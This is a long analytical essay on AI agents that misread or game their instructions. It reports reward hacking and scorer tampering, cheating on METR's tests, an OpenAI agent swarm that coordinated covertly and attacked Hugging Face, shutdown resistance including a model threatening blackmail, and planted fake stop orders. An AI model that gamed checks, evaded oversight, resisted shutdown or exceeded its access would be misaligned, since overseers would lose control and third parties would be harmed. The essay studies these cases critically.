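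Rogero also reports cases outside tests. The research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken the checks on an agent's work. It found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. Rogero also cites a review by the coding company Cursor, which used a model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test. Cursor judged that 63% of the successes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. This defeats the purpose of a test, but employers expect a good engineer to look for an existing fix first, so the figure is less damning than it looks.

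### Where the literal genie went

Rogero's oddest example shows that literal-mindedness survives in training. OpenAI trained a model with a scoring system meant to reward a nerdy personality. The system favoured replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of the model's replies to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, though no user had asked for them and nobody at OpenAI wanted them.

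A language model can work out what a person probably means by "nerdy", but the procedure that trains it only strengthens whatever scores well, as Wiener said of machines with a fixed criterion of merit. So the developer who writes the score is still in the position of Midas, though the user typing a request to the finished model usually isn't. The developer's problem still affects users, because habits that score well in training turn up later in the finished model. Rogero cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, of what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with a grader's preferences. The model mostly followed the grader's preferences, and did so increasingly as training went on.

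One remedy is to reword the wish. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, it showed much less of this bad behaviour. A plausible reason is that a model taking a permitted shortcut is following instructions, so training no longer rewards it for disobeying them. Rogero says that nobody understands well why the method works and that it has known gaps.

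Reward hacking also limits what Barnett's function could achieve. Even if developers trained an AI to get high marks from a perfect judge of outcomes, the AI could get them by tampering with the judge. In another of METR's examples, o3 replaced part of the scoring program so that it always returned a perfect score, so the original scorer's quality made no difference. METR expects the same problem with a human or AI judge, since a model can improve its marks by convincing the judge that an answer is good. Punishing the shortcuts that a monitor catches may not be enough, because it also rewards the shortcuts that the monitor misses. Barnett could reply that developers can keep the judge out of the model's reach and fix each loophole as they find it. METR recommends something similar, but how well it works depends on finding the loopholes.

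### Eleven hours or 270

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
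|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks could be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, depending on how cheating is counted.

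METR defines cheating as using bugs in the test environment or strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, though it thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks also affects the rate.

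METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. The lowest figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Wiener feared that a machine would win a nominal victory on points. The result here is milder but inconvenient, because the scores are no longer a reliable measure of how good the machine is.

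METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught similar behaviour through its internal monitoring and reported it to METR, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably show up too. METR would worry more if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and press team had to approve the post, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

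### The genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, propose a single measure for these failures. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, usually of income. They define the genie coefficient as the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what the AI did. Taken literally, this definition gives a perfect score to a genie that does precisely what the user asked. They plainly mean the gap between what the AI did and what the user had in mind, and their later essay on the three incidents defines it that way.

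Their standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They name two kinds of failure after figures in the stories. A "Dionysus" system (after the Greek name for Bacchus) reads the request literally and returns something useless. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes your phone number. A "golem" system gets you exactly what you wanted but does damage in the process. Asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everybody else. Plain mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's sales figures instead of the third's, don't count, and neither do cases where an outsider tricks the system.

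They want tests that run in a sealed copy of a real system, make bad shortcuts tempting, and include some tasks nobody could complete honestly. Graders would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and judge a system by its worst behaviour. They would also run the same model inside different software, because the software determines which tools the model can use and how freely. Graders would also have to check that the work got done, because a system could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

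Nobody appears to have measured the genie coefficient yet. Essays for general readers have proposed it without giving a formula or any scores. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), a repost of its inventors' Guardian essay, says that nothing scores whether a system does what you actually meant. *The Genie Problem* (2026), from the newsletter EHO Musings, objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. The objection seems fair. For example, the benchmark *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) uses scenarios to test agents on what users leave unsaid. There is still no single measure that covers different kinds of work and counts the damage.

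*InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) had AI agents build websites for simulated users who did not mention everything they wanted. The agents understood the overall aim well but rarely noticed or asked about missing requirements. Missing information hurt their work more than confusing instructions did. The stronger models also added more things that nobody had requested.

*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether a model knows when to act, when to ask first and when to request more information. It also reports results for a three-line rule that only looks for certain words, such as words that suggest risk. The rule was written with knowledge of the test, to show that agreement with human judges proves little. It agreed with them in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. When a scenario was changed in one respect that ought to matter, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 cases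 (about 19%), while the models changed theirs in 46% to 71%. The model that agreed with the judges most often never changed how often it acted when the stakes were raised. A company that competed on a genie coefficient could likewise end up with a high score that proves little.

### Sorting the accidents

A system may misunderstand a request. It may also understand the request but fail to supply a limit that the person left out. In a third kind of failure, which could be called disregard, the limit or the intention is plain enough and the system ignores it. METR's added sentences are a rough way to tell these failures apart, because a clearer request should fix the first two but won't do much for the third.

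| Case | Likeliest failure | Would a clearer request have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Image tool told to make a student's headshot more professional | Misunderstanding | Probably |
| Shopping agent told to find cheap eggs | Between misunderstanding and a missing limit | Yes |
| Agent that deleted a company's database | A missing limit or disregard | It depends on the instructions |
| Agent that booked a full gym class | A missing limit | Probably |
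| OpenAI's hacking test | Disregard | Doubtful; the limit was already there |
| o3's graphics program | Disregard | Hardly, to judge by METR's added sentences |

The headshot and egg examples come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts failures by what goes wrong between person and agent. The image tool lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes. It had evidently learned a wrong and ugly idea of what "professional" means, so this was a true misreading and had little to do with cunning. When a user asked OpenAI's shopping agent, Operator, to find eggs, it bought a dozen. The paper treats this as going beyond what she thought she had delegated, and most people would agree that a request to find eggs is not permission to buy them.

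The same paper lists a coding agent in the program Cursor that deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, apparently the April 2026 incident that Schneier and Raghavan describe. If nobody had told the agent to leave the data alone, it was missing an instruction that few people would think to give. If somebody had told it, or if it had to get round a protection, it disregarded a limit. An investigator would therefore want to read the agent's instructions before concluding that it misunderstood them.

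The gym case may be an example of disregard, although it looks like the clearest case of a missing limit. Any current chatbot would say, if asked, that cancelling strangers' bookings is wrong. The agent that did it probably had the same knowledge available and either did not apply it or gave it no weight. The difference between a missing limit and disregard then depends on whether the system considered the strangers at all, which an outsider can seldom tell.

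In their Guardian essay, Schneier and Raghavan say that the model in OpenAI's hacking test took its goal of a high score literally. This explains why it sought the answers but not why it got past the barriers around the test. The best defence of the model is METR's point about games. Testers who set a system a hacking exercise with its safety filters switched off have invited it to treat barriers as obstacles, and it may have misjudged where the exercise ended. That would make the break-in partly a misunderstanding, but this is not very reassuring because the engineers had denied the model internet access.

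The sorting also affects who should answer for the damage. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be responsible for the plain intent of their requests, and that an AI misbehaves when it violates their reasonable meaning. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that a company which builds a bridge from steel it knows to be unreliable cannot excuse itself by saying it never meant the bridge to fall. This reply is strong when a business gives an unreliable agent access to its database, but weaker against someone who only wanted a gym class and had no way of knowing what his software might try. In his case, the company that sold the software seems responsible.

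### Pleasing the wisher

In every case so far, a system gave people less than they wanted or damaged something along the way. A system can also fail by agreeing too readily. In Ovid, Bacchus grants Midas a wish that Midas comes to regret. Bacchus understands both the words and the consequences, and he should have warned Midas before granting it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after release because the updated model flattered people and endorsed almost anything they proposed. The company said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Westly's *The Two Genie Game* illustrates a similar danger, in which training favours whatever leaves the wisher satisfied. If people rate a reply that praises their business plan above one that points out a flaw in it, training pushes the model towards praise.

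*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, lists "agreement bias" and "over-positivity toward the user" among the failures. In one example, a person discussing a software design remarks that the conversation feels unfocused. He wants a better conversation, but the agent tells him he is completely right, thanks him for being so direct and apologises at length, without asking what he means or trying to bring the discussion back to the point.

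Flattery is hard to detect with a measure such as the genie coefficient, because someone who asks whether his plan is good and is told that it is may feel that the system did exactly what he meant. The reasonable-person standard helps a little, since a reasonable person who asks for an opinion wants an honest one. It helps less with orders. If a man tells an agent to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant, his wish is clear, and an agent that does so at once has neither misread him nor ignored a limit. Most people would want the agent to mention the risk first, but few would want it to refuse or keep raising the matter.

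## Do AI systems keep going when they should stop?

Ordinary software tends to fail by freezing or crashing. Schneier and Raghavan observe that AI agents increasingly fail by carrying on in a direction that nobody wants. The apprentice's broom fails in the same way when it keeps fetching water after the bath is full. The best evidence so far about agents that keep working after they have done enough comes from an attack in July 2026. However, nobody seems to have told those agents to stop, so the evidence on whether agents obey an order to stop comes mostly from experiments.

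### Twelve hundred agents

Early accounts of OpenAI's July hacking test described models that broke out to find the answers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That account changed on 26 August, when OpenAI published its findings alongside an outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

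OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents on the message board were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and some may have no solution. The agents seldom gave up, and the ones that reasoned longest drove most of the attack.

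The agents also had less reason to continue than they thought. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test online and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. METR judges that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some agents were still attacking days after they had the right code, and they gained nothing by it.

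This closely resembles Soares's broom, which fetches more water because it can never be sure that the cauldron is full. The agents had already achieved their goal, but they broke into another company because of a remaining doubt. The resemblance doesn't prove that they were calculating probabilities, but it gives Soares's argument a real example, which the film could not. OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating and names attempts to look up solutions as a main cause. The two explanations may describe different stages of the same search. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

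OpenAI thinks training contributed. Attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of the tools had become more common during a training run behind the main model, and the training then reinforced them. The setting also mattered, because OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections that surround its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it built after the event, but the result is a reason not to expect the same conduct from a chatbot at home.

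The broom is a poor guide to how the agents treated one another. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Unlike the broom's splinters, they also discussed whether to go on. When one agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, others waited for permission. Another agent had stopped because it thought the plan unauthorised, but it went ahead after a third agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some left the board altogether, and one of them wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

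### Finding out afterwards

Wiener expected people to understand what a fast machine had done only when it was too late to change it. The dates in OpenAI's account are mostly consistent with this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
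| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal service; repairing it also wipes the board |
| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
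| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were involved |

OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the attack had ended. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had used, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its defenders included AI agents, which helped it deal with the speed of the attacking agents.

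Speed explains only some of the delay, though. OpenAI had about seven weeks between the first sighting in late May and the alert of 19 July. The team that saw the message board did not make its significance clear to the people who handled the breakdown on 5 July, who cleared the board without realising what it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Unlike Wiener's ataxic patient, who cannot feel his legs, OpenAI received the signals, but they did not reach whoever could have stopped the tests.

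The repair on 5 July is the closest parallel in this story to the apprentice's axe. It was a sensible response to a broken service, but it did not fix the cause.

The attack was also hard to understand afterwards. METR had so much to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, agents had falsified some of the contents, always on a small scale. METR could not say why so many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The attack faded partly for reasons that nobody outside OpenAI has explained.

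OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved that monitoring with what it learned from the investigation, and known behaviour is easier to catch. Wiener's point about dangers that nobody has recognised still applies to the next incident. A new rule seems more useful. Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Wiener had supposed that people would have to understand a machine before switching it off. The rule removes that requirement, though it will sometimes stop harmless work.

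Stuart Russell calls the July events a significant loss of control, because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives his remark alongside a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI clearly failed to constrain its agents. It is harder to say whether it could have stopped them on 11 July, because it didn't try until the 19th, when it began ending the runs. Its summary mentions no agent that resisted.

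### Telling a model to stop

In the best-known shutdown experiment, whose results Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told the model that the next command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

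Schlatter and colleagues then explicitly told models in the prompt to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. It resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. The rate dropped to 2% only when the prompt ranked shutdown above any other instruction.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist in some situations but doubts that the study shows much more. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, it was one study of one task, and the stubborn resistance came mostly from a single model. He also cites a test in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. On this reading, the original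 prompt was ambiguous because it gave two instructions that could not both be followed, without specifying which took priority.

The ambiguity explains why the wording changed the results so much. It doesn't explain as well why the models resolved it by finishing the task, when a cautious assistant given conflicting orders would stop and ask. Models that resist stopping until someone tells them the stop order takes priority over the task behave like Soares's broom, which has no fear of death either. So the two readings agree that the experiment shows no wish to survive. They differ over how reassuring the remedy is, because someone has to remember to state the priority every time, and wishes in the old tales go wrong when the wisher leaves out something just as obvious.

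Thorstad also describes an Anthropic experiment that showed a more troubling kind of behaviour, because the model tried to coerce the person who could switch it off. Claude 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The situation was fictional, and this one result does not show how often a model would do the same in a real office.

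### A stop word that anyone can say

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. Thornley, whose theorem Thorstad questions, is a co-author. The researchers took records of agents partway through programming jobs, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, 150 jobs, six wordings of the request and ten points in each job. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator.

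The models usually stopped. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time on each of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights are public, failed in 11.7% of tests on one set, and in the developers' sessions it disobeyed 18.2% of the requests that simply told it to stop.

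Some models treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others checked the signature, found it genuine and still did not stop. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the disobedient replies came after the model had confirmed the signature. An unclear prompt doesn't explain these replies very well. A few are less alarming than they look, because the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the model tried to submit finished work first, as many employees would.

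Biyani and colleagues first ran the requests as plain text, with no signature to check. In a separate test, they planted a fake order to stop in files the agent had to read, which the agent should have ignored. The table shows the results on one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Disobeyed a genuine stop, signature available | Disobeyed a genuine stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake stop |
|---|---|---|---|
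| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Models that obey every instruction to stop also tend to obey strangers. This problem doesn't arise in Goethe's ballad, because only two people are in the house. If anyone can halt an agent by writing "stop" in a file, a competitor or a vandal can do it too, so an agent is right to be a little suspicious. Suspicion was the most common reason models gave for carrying on in Terminal-Bench 2, though they used the signature check in few of those replies.

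OpenAI has responded to the July attack in part by training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. This should help agents resist a "GO" message, but it could also make them less likely to obey a real order to stop, unless they can reliably tell who sent it. The training may have other side effects. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone unauthorised, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that training against planted instructions was the cause.

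Low rates still matter when there are many agents. If 700 agents each ignored a stop order 1.4% of the time, about ten would carry on, and at 11.7% about 82 would. But these figures count only a model's first response, or its response after checking the signature, and a real operator can repeat the order or end the program. The test's designers also acknowledge that it misses some failures. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the order would get a perfect score. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other AI systems as judges, which judged the programming tasks very easy to recognise as tests but the developers' sessions about as natural as real use.

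### Never give up

In an incident of October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task to see what they would do, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. It asked them for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, supposedly from a test owned by the research group Epoch AI. This account comes from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report, so the details need some caution.

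About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for confidential information, and some posed as its staff. Epoch AI opened a message line for the agents to write to its employees and received 487 messages in three hours. After Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

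The experiment resembles a version of the story in which the apprentice orders the broom never to stop, and so can hardly blame it for the flood. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents with ordinary instructions. They suggest that people who add "never give up" to a prompt, as a seemingly harmless way to get more effort, may be asking for more than they want. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the events of July and has begun rewarding models that recognise an impossible task and stop or ask for help.

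The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which an agent built by a major developer went against what its user wanted, escaped from a test or made up its results. This count can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many failures went unreported.

### Mops and buckets

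Newspapers were quick to compare the July attack to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. In August, a columnist for South Africa's Sunday Times recalled in *The AI Pandora's Box is open* how Mickey Mouse's multiplying mops and buckets had frightened her as a small child. She wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that the mops and buckets "got away from them". The comparison fits in several ways. Mickey wants to escape a dull chore, as people do when they hand work to agents. The trouble comes from the number and persistence of the mops and buckets, and it spreads faster than he can respond.

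The column then compares the agents to toddlers escaping from a crèche and, in the same sentence, to the Crips and the Bloods, two American street gangs. Within a few paragraphs it adds Pandora's box, the genie in the bottle, a machine that turns the world into paper clips and HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A gang and HAL have intentions of their own, while a mop has none, so a reader could finish the column without knowing whether the agents need clearer instructions, tighter containment or punishment. The mixture shows how easily a story about a mindless servant becomes one about a rebellion. The column is meant to be funny, though, and it describes the message boards and break-ins roughly as they happened.

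Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes that complaint about all the coverage, calling "rogue" an unhelpful way of treating software as a person that makes good headlines but obscures the real issues. The word does hide the fact that OpenAI designed the test, chose to run it with fewer protections and missed the warnings. But comparing the agents to the apprentice's broom would mislead in the other direction. Unlike the broom, they formed a theory of how their work would be scored, acted on it and tried to alter the record. Their theory was wrong, which makes them less like masterminds.

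A reader commenting on Schneier and Raghavan's essay remembered the apprentice watching in distress from the stairs and asked, "Where is Yen Sid when we need him?" Yen Sid, the sorcerer in *Fantasia*, dries the house with a gesture. The nearest equivalents in July were Hugging Face's security staff, who stopped the agents only piece by piece and did not know whom they were fighting, and an alert at OpenAI that went off six days after the attack had ended.

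Perez thinks the idea of a single switch misleads lawmakers, because many people and companies share control of an agent, and stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. He had two language models classify some 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and in about 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. This is weaker evidence of runaway machines than it seems, since the cases include deepfakes and fraud, and a system that someone stops in time is less likely to get into such a database at all. More usefully, he found that people dealing with deepfakes and fraud mainly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while those dealing with vehicles, robots and agents mainly lacked the technical means.

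Sometimes people could easily stop a machine but don't. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later.

Organisations have begun to treat stopping AI agents as something to rehearse. On 23 November Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that banks were tightening the controls on their own agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" before any agent gets access to important systems. The organisation tells one or more agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach anything. The drill doesn't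 rely on the agents' good behaviour, because it checks their access as well as their answers. It also gives staff practice in stopping them.

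## Can a released technology be taken back?

A bank that rehearses shutting down its AI agents knows roughly how many it has and who runs them. Nobody could hold such a drill for AI as a whole. People who doubt that anyone could withdraw AI often say that Pandora's box is open or that the genie is out of the bottle. The Sunday Times columnist who remembered Mickey Mouse's mops used the phrase about Pandora's box as her title and asked whether anyone can put the genie back in the bottle.

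Both phrases imply that people cannot take back what they have released. That is a reason to be careful before a release, since a mistake would be permanent, but afterwards it easily becomes a reason to do nothing about the technology, since no action would undo the release.

### Too early, then too late

When OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, it warned, without referring to the myths, that attackers could retrain such models to do harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI had tried the retraining itself and judged the danger acceptable. That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed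 safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

Donald Trump made the opposite argument in July 2025, when he presented his administration's AI plan. He compared the industry to a newborn baby that has to grow and said "We can't stop it", either with politics or foolish rules. Musk later said that he too saw no way to stop AI's momentum, but he still wanted inspections. Mint's opinion piece *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* argues that a pause can work, but it also summarises the opposing case that regulation is unlikely to be effective and that a pause would not last because the United States and China each fear falling behind.

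Other people accept that the release is permanent and still want rules. In *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026), the Winnipeg Free Press begins by writing that the genie is "most definitely out of the bottle" and has little chance of being put back. The newspaper is alarmed that the people who released the genie now say it has begun "granting wishes to itself". In January 2025 António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, told the General Assembly that people had opened a modern Pandora's box, that out-of-control technology was among its worst ills, and that hope was still inside.

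"We should not regulate this" follows from "we cannot undo this" only if regulating a technology means undoing it, and it usually doesn't. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that the United States developed and regulated railroads, nuclear energy and dangerous medicines. She adds that laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive business already cover AI companies, and that several judges have let such lawsuits proceed. Her argument works well for harms that a court can put right with money but less well for harms that nobody could repair, which is presumably why she also asks for mandatory testing.

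The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why the two arguments so often follow one another. A new technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Opponents of regulation can therefore say "too early" and later "too late", and each may sound reasonable at the time. Collingridge's argument still leaves late change possible, though. Karpf (2026) goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

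### The lid in the stories

In the *Nights*, the fisherman tricks the jinni back into the jar, contrary to the proverb that a genie can't be put back in its bottle. But he faces only one jinni, which is standing in front of him, and he still has the lid. People trying to take back a released technology may not have these advantages.

In Hesiod, Pandora closes her jar after the plagues have escaped. Closing it doesn't bring them back, but it does keep hope inside. People who say that Pandora's box is open usually forget that she shut it. Mayor's reading of Pandora as a manufactured being is about whether to accept a gift, while that saying is about what can still be done after someone has accepted it.

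Readers have argued since antiquity about what it means that hope stayed in Pandora's jar. The Greek word, *elpis*, can mean an expectation of good or bad.

In the popular reading, which Guterres used, hope remains in Pandora's jar as a comfort. A storage jar keeps things for a household, so hope in the jar is hope that people still have. But the plagues afflict people because they got out, so the jar would have to preserve hope for people but keep the plagues away from them. If the jar works the same way for both, people have no hope at all. That reading is consistent but hard to reconcile with life, or with Hesiod, who later in the poem scolds the idle man for living on empty hope.

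That line supports a darker view, that hope was in the jar because it is an evil. Friedrich Nietzsche argued in 1878 that it is the worst of the evils, since it persuades people to go on living and so prolongs their torment. A gentler possibility is that *elpis* here means foreknowledge of misfortune, and that Zeus spared people by shutting it in. This would fit *Prometheus Bound*, where people are better off when they stop foreseeing their deaths. The fable-writer Babrius avoided the puzzle by filling the jar with good things. In his version a man lifts the lid, everything else flies back to the gods, and only hope stays with mankind.

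Hesiod's lines do not settle the disagreement, but it is useful to anyone who answers "the box is open" with "but hope remains". Hope can be a reason to work on a problem or an excuse to wait for it to go away.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Published weights are the part of AI most like Hesiod's plagues. They are files, and a copy works as well as the original. The developer can delete its own copy but has no list of the others, and a licence that forbids misuse cannot delete the files from other people's computers. Other people can also retrain the model until its safeguards stop working.

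The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, those with published weights, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a company that withholds a capability keeps it from everyone else for only about four months. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could repair their software, and by this estimate they would have had until roughly August. This is only a rough guide, since open models may trail by a different amount in hacking than in general ability.

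The effect of a pause by the leading company alone also depends on why open models lag behind. If their developers work independently, a six-week pause shrinks a gap of about 17 weeks to 11 and achieves little. If they rely on the leader, for instance by training their models on its answers, the pause slows the whole field. The gap may then hardly change.

Unlike a plague, a model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the largest models need expensive machines that few people own. These limits may be weakening. AFP's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI* mentions an Anthropic report suggesting that small models may be only months away from behaving like computer worms, which copy themselves from one device to the next. A model that did this would spread without anyone choosing to download it.

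Even then, people would have options short of recall. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards and was still on many of them years later, but defenders seized the internet addresses it used to receive instructions, and it did far less damage than they had feared. Knowledge of a software flaw can't be taken back either, but the software can be repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have released repaired versions. They had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released the correction.

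### Models that stay with their owners

A hosted model, which customers use over the internet while the company keeps the weights, is closer to the fisherman's jinni because its owner can withdraw it. OpenAI did this with the flattering update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic did it with Fable 5 three days after launch. Customers can make withdrawal hard. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

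Holding back a model that nobody uses yet is easier. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI dropped the model's October launch after internal tests in which it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later.

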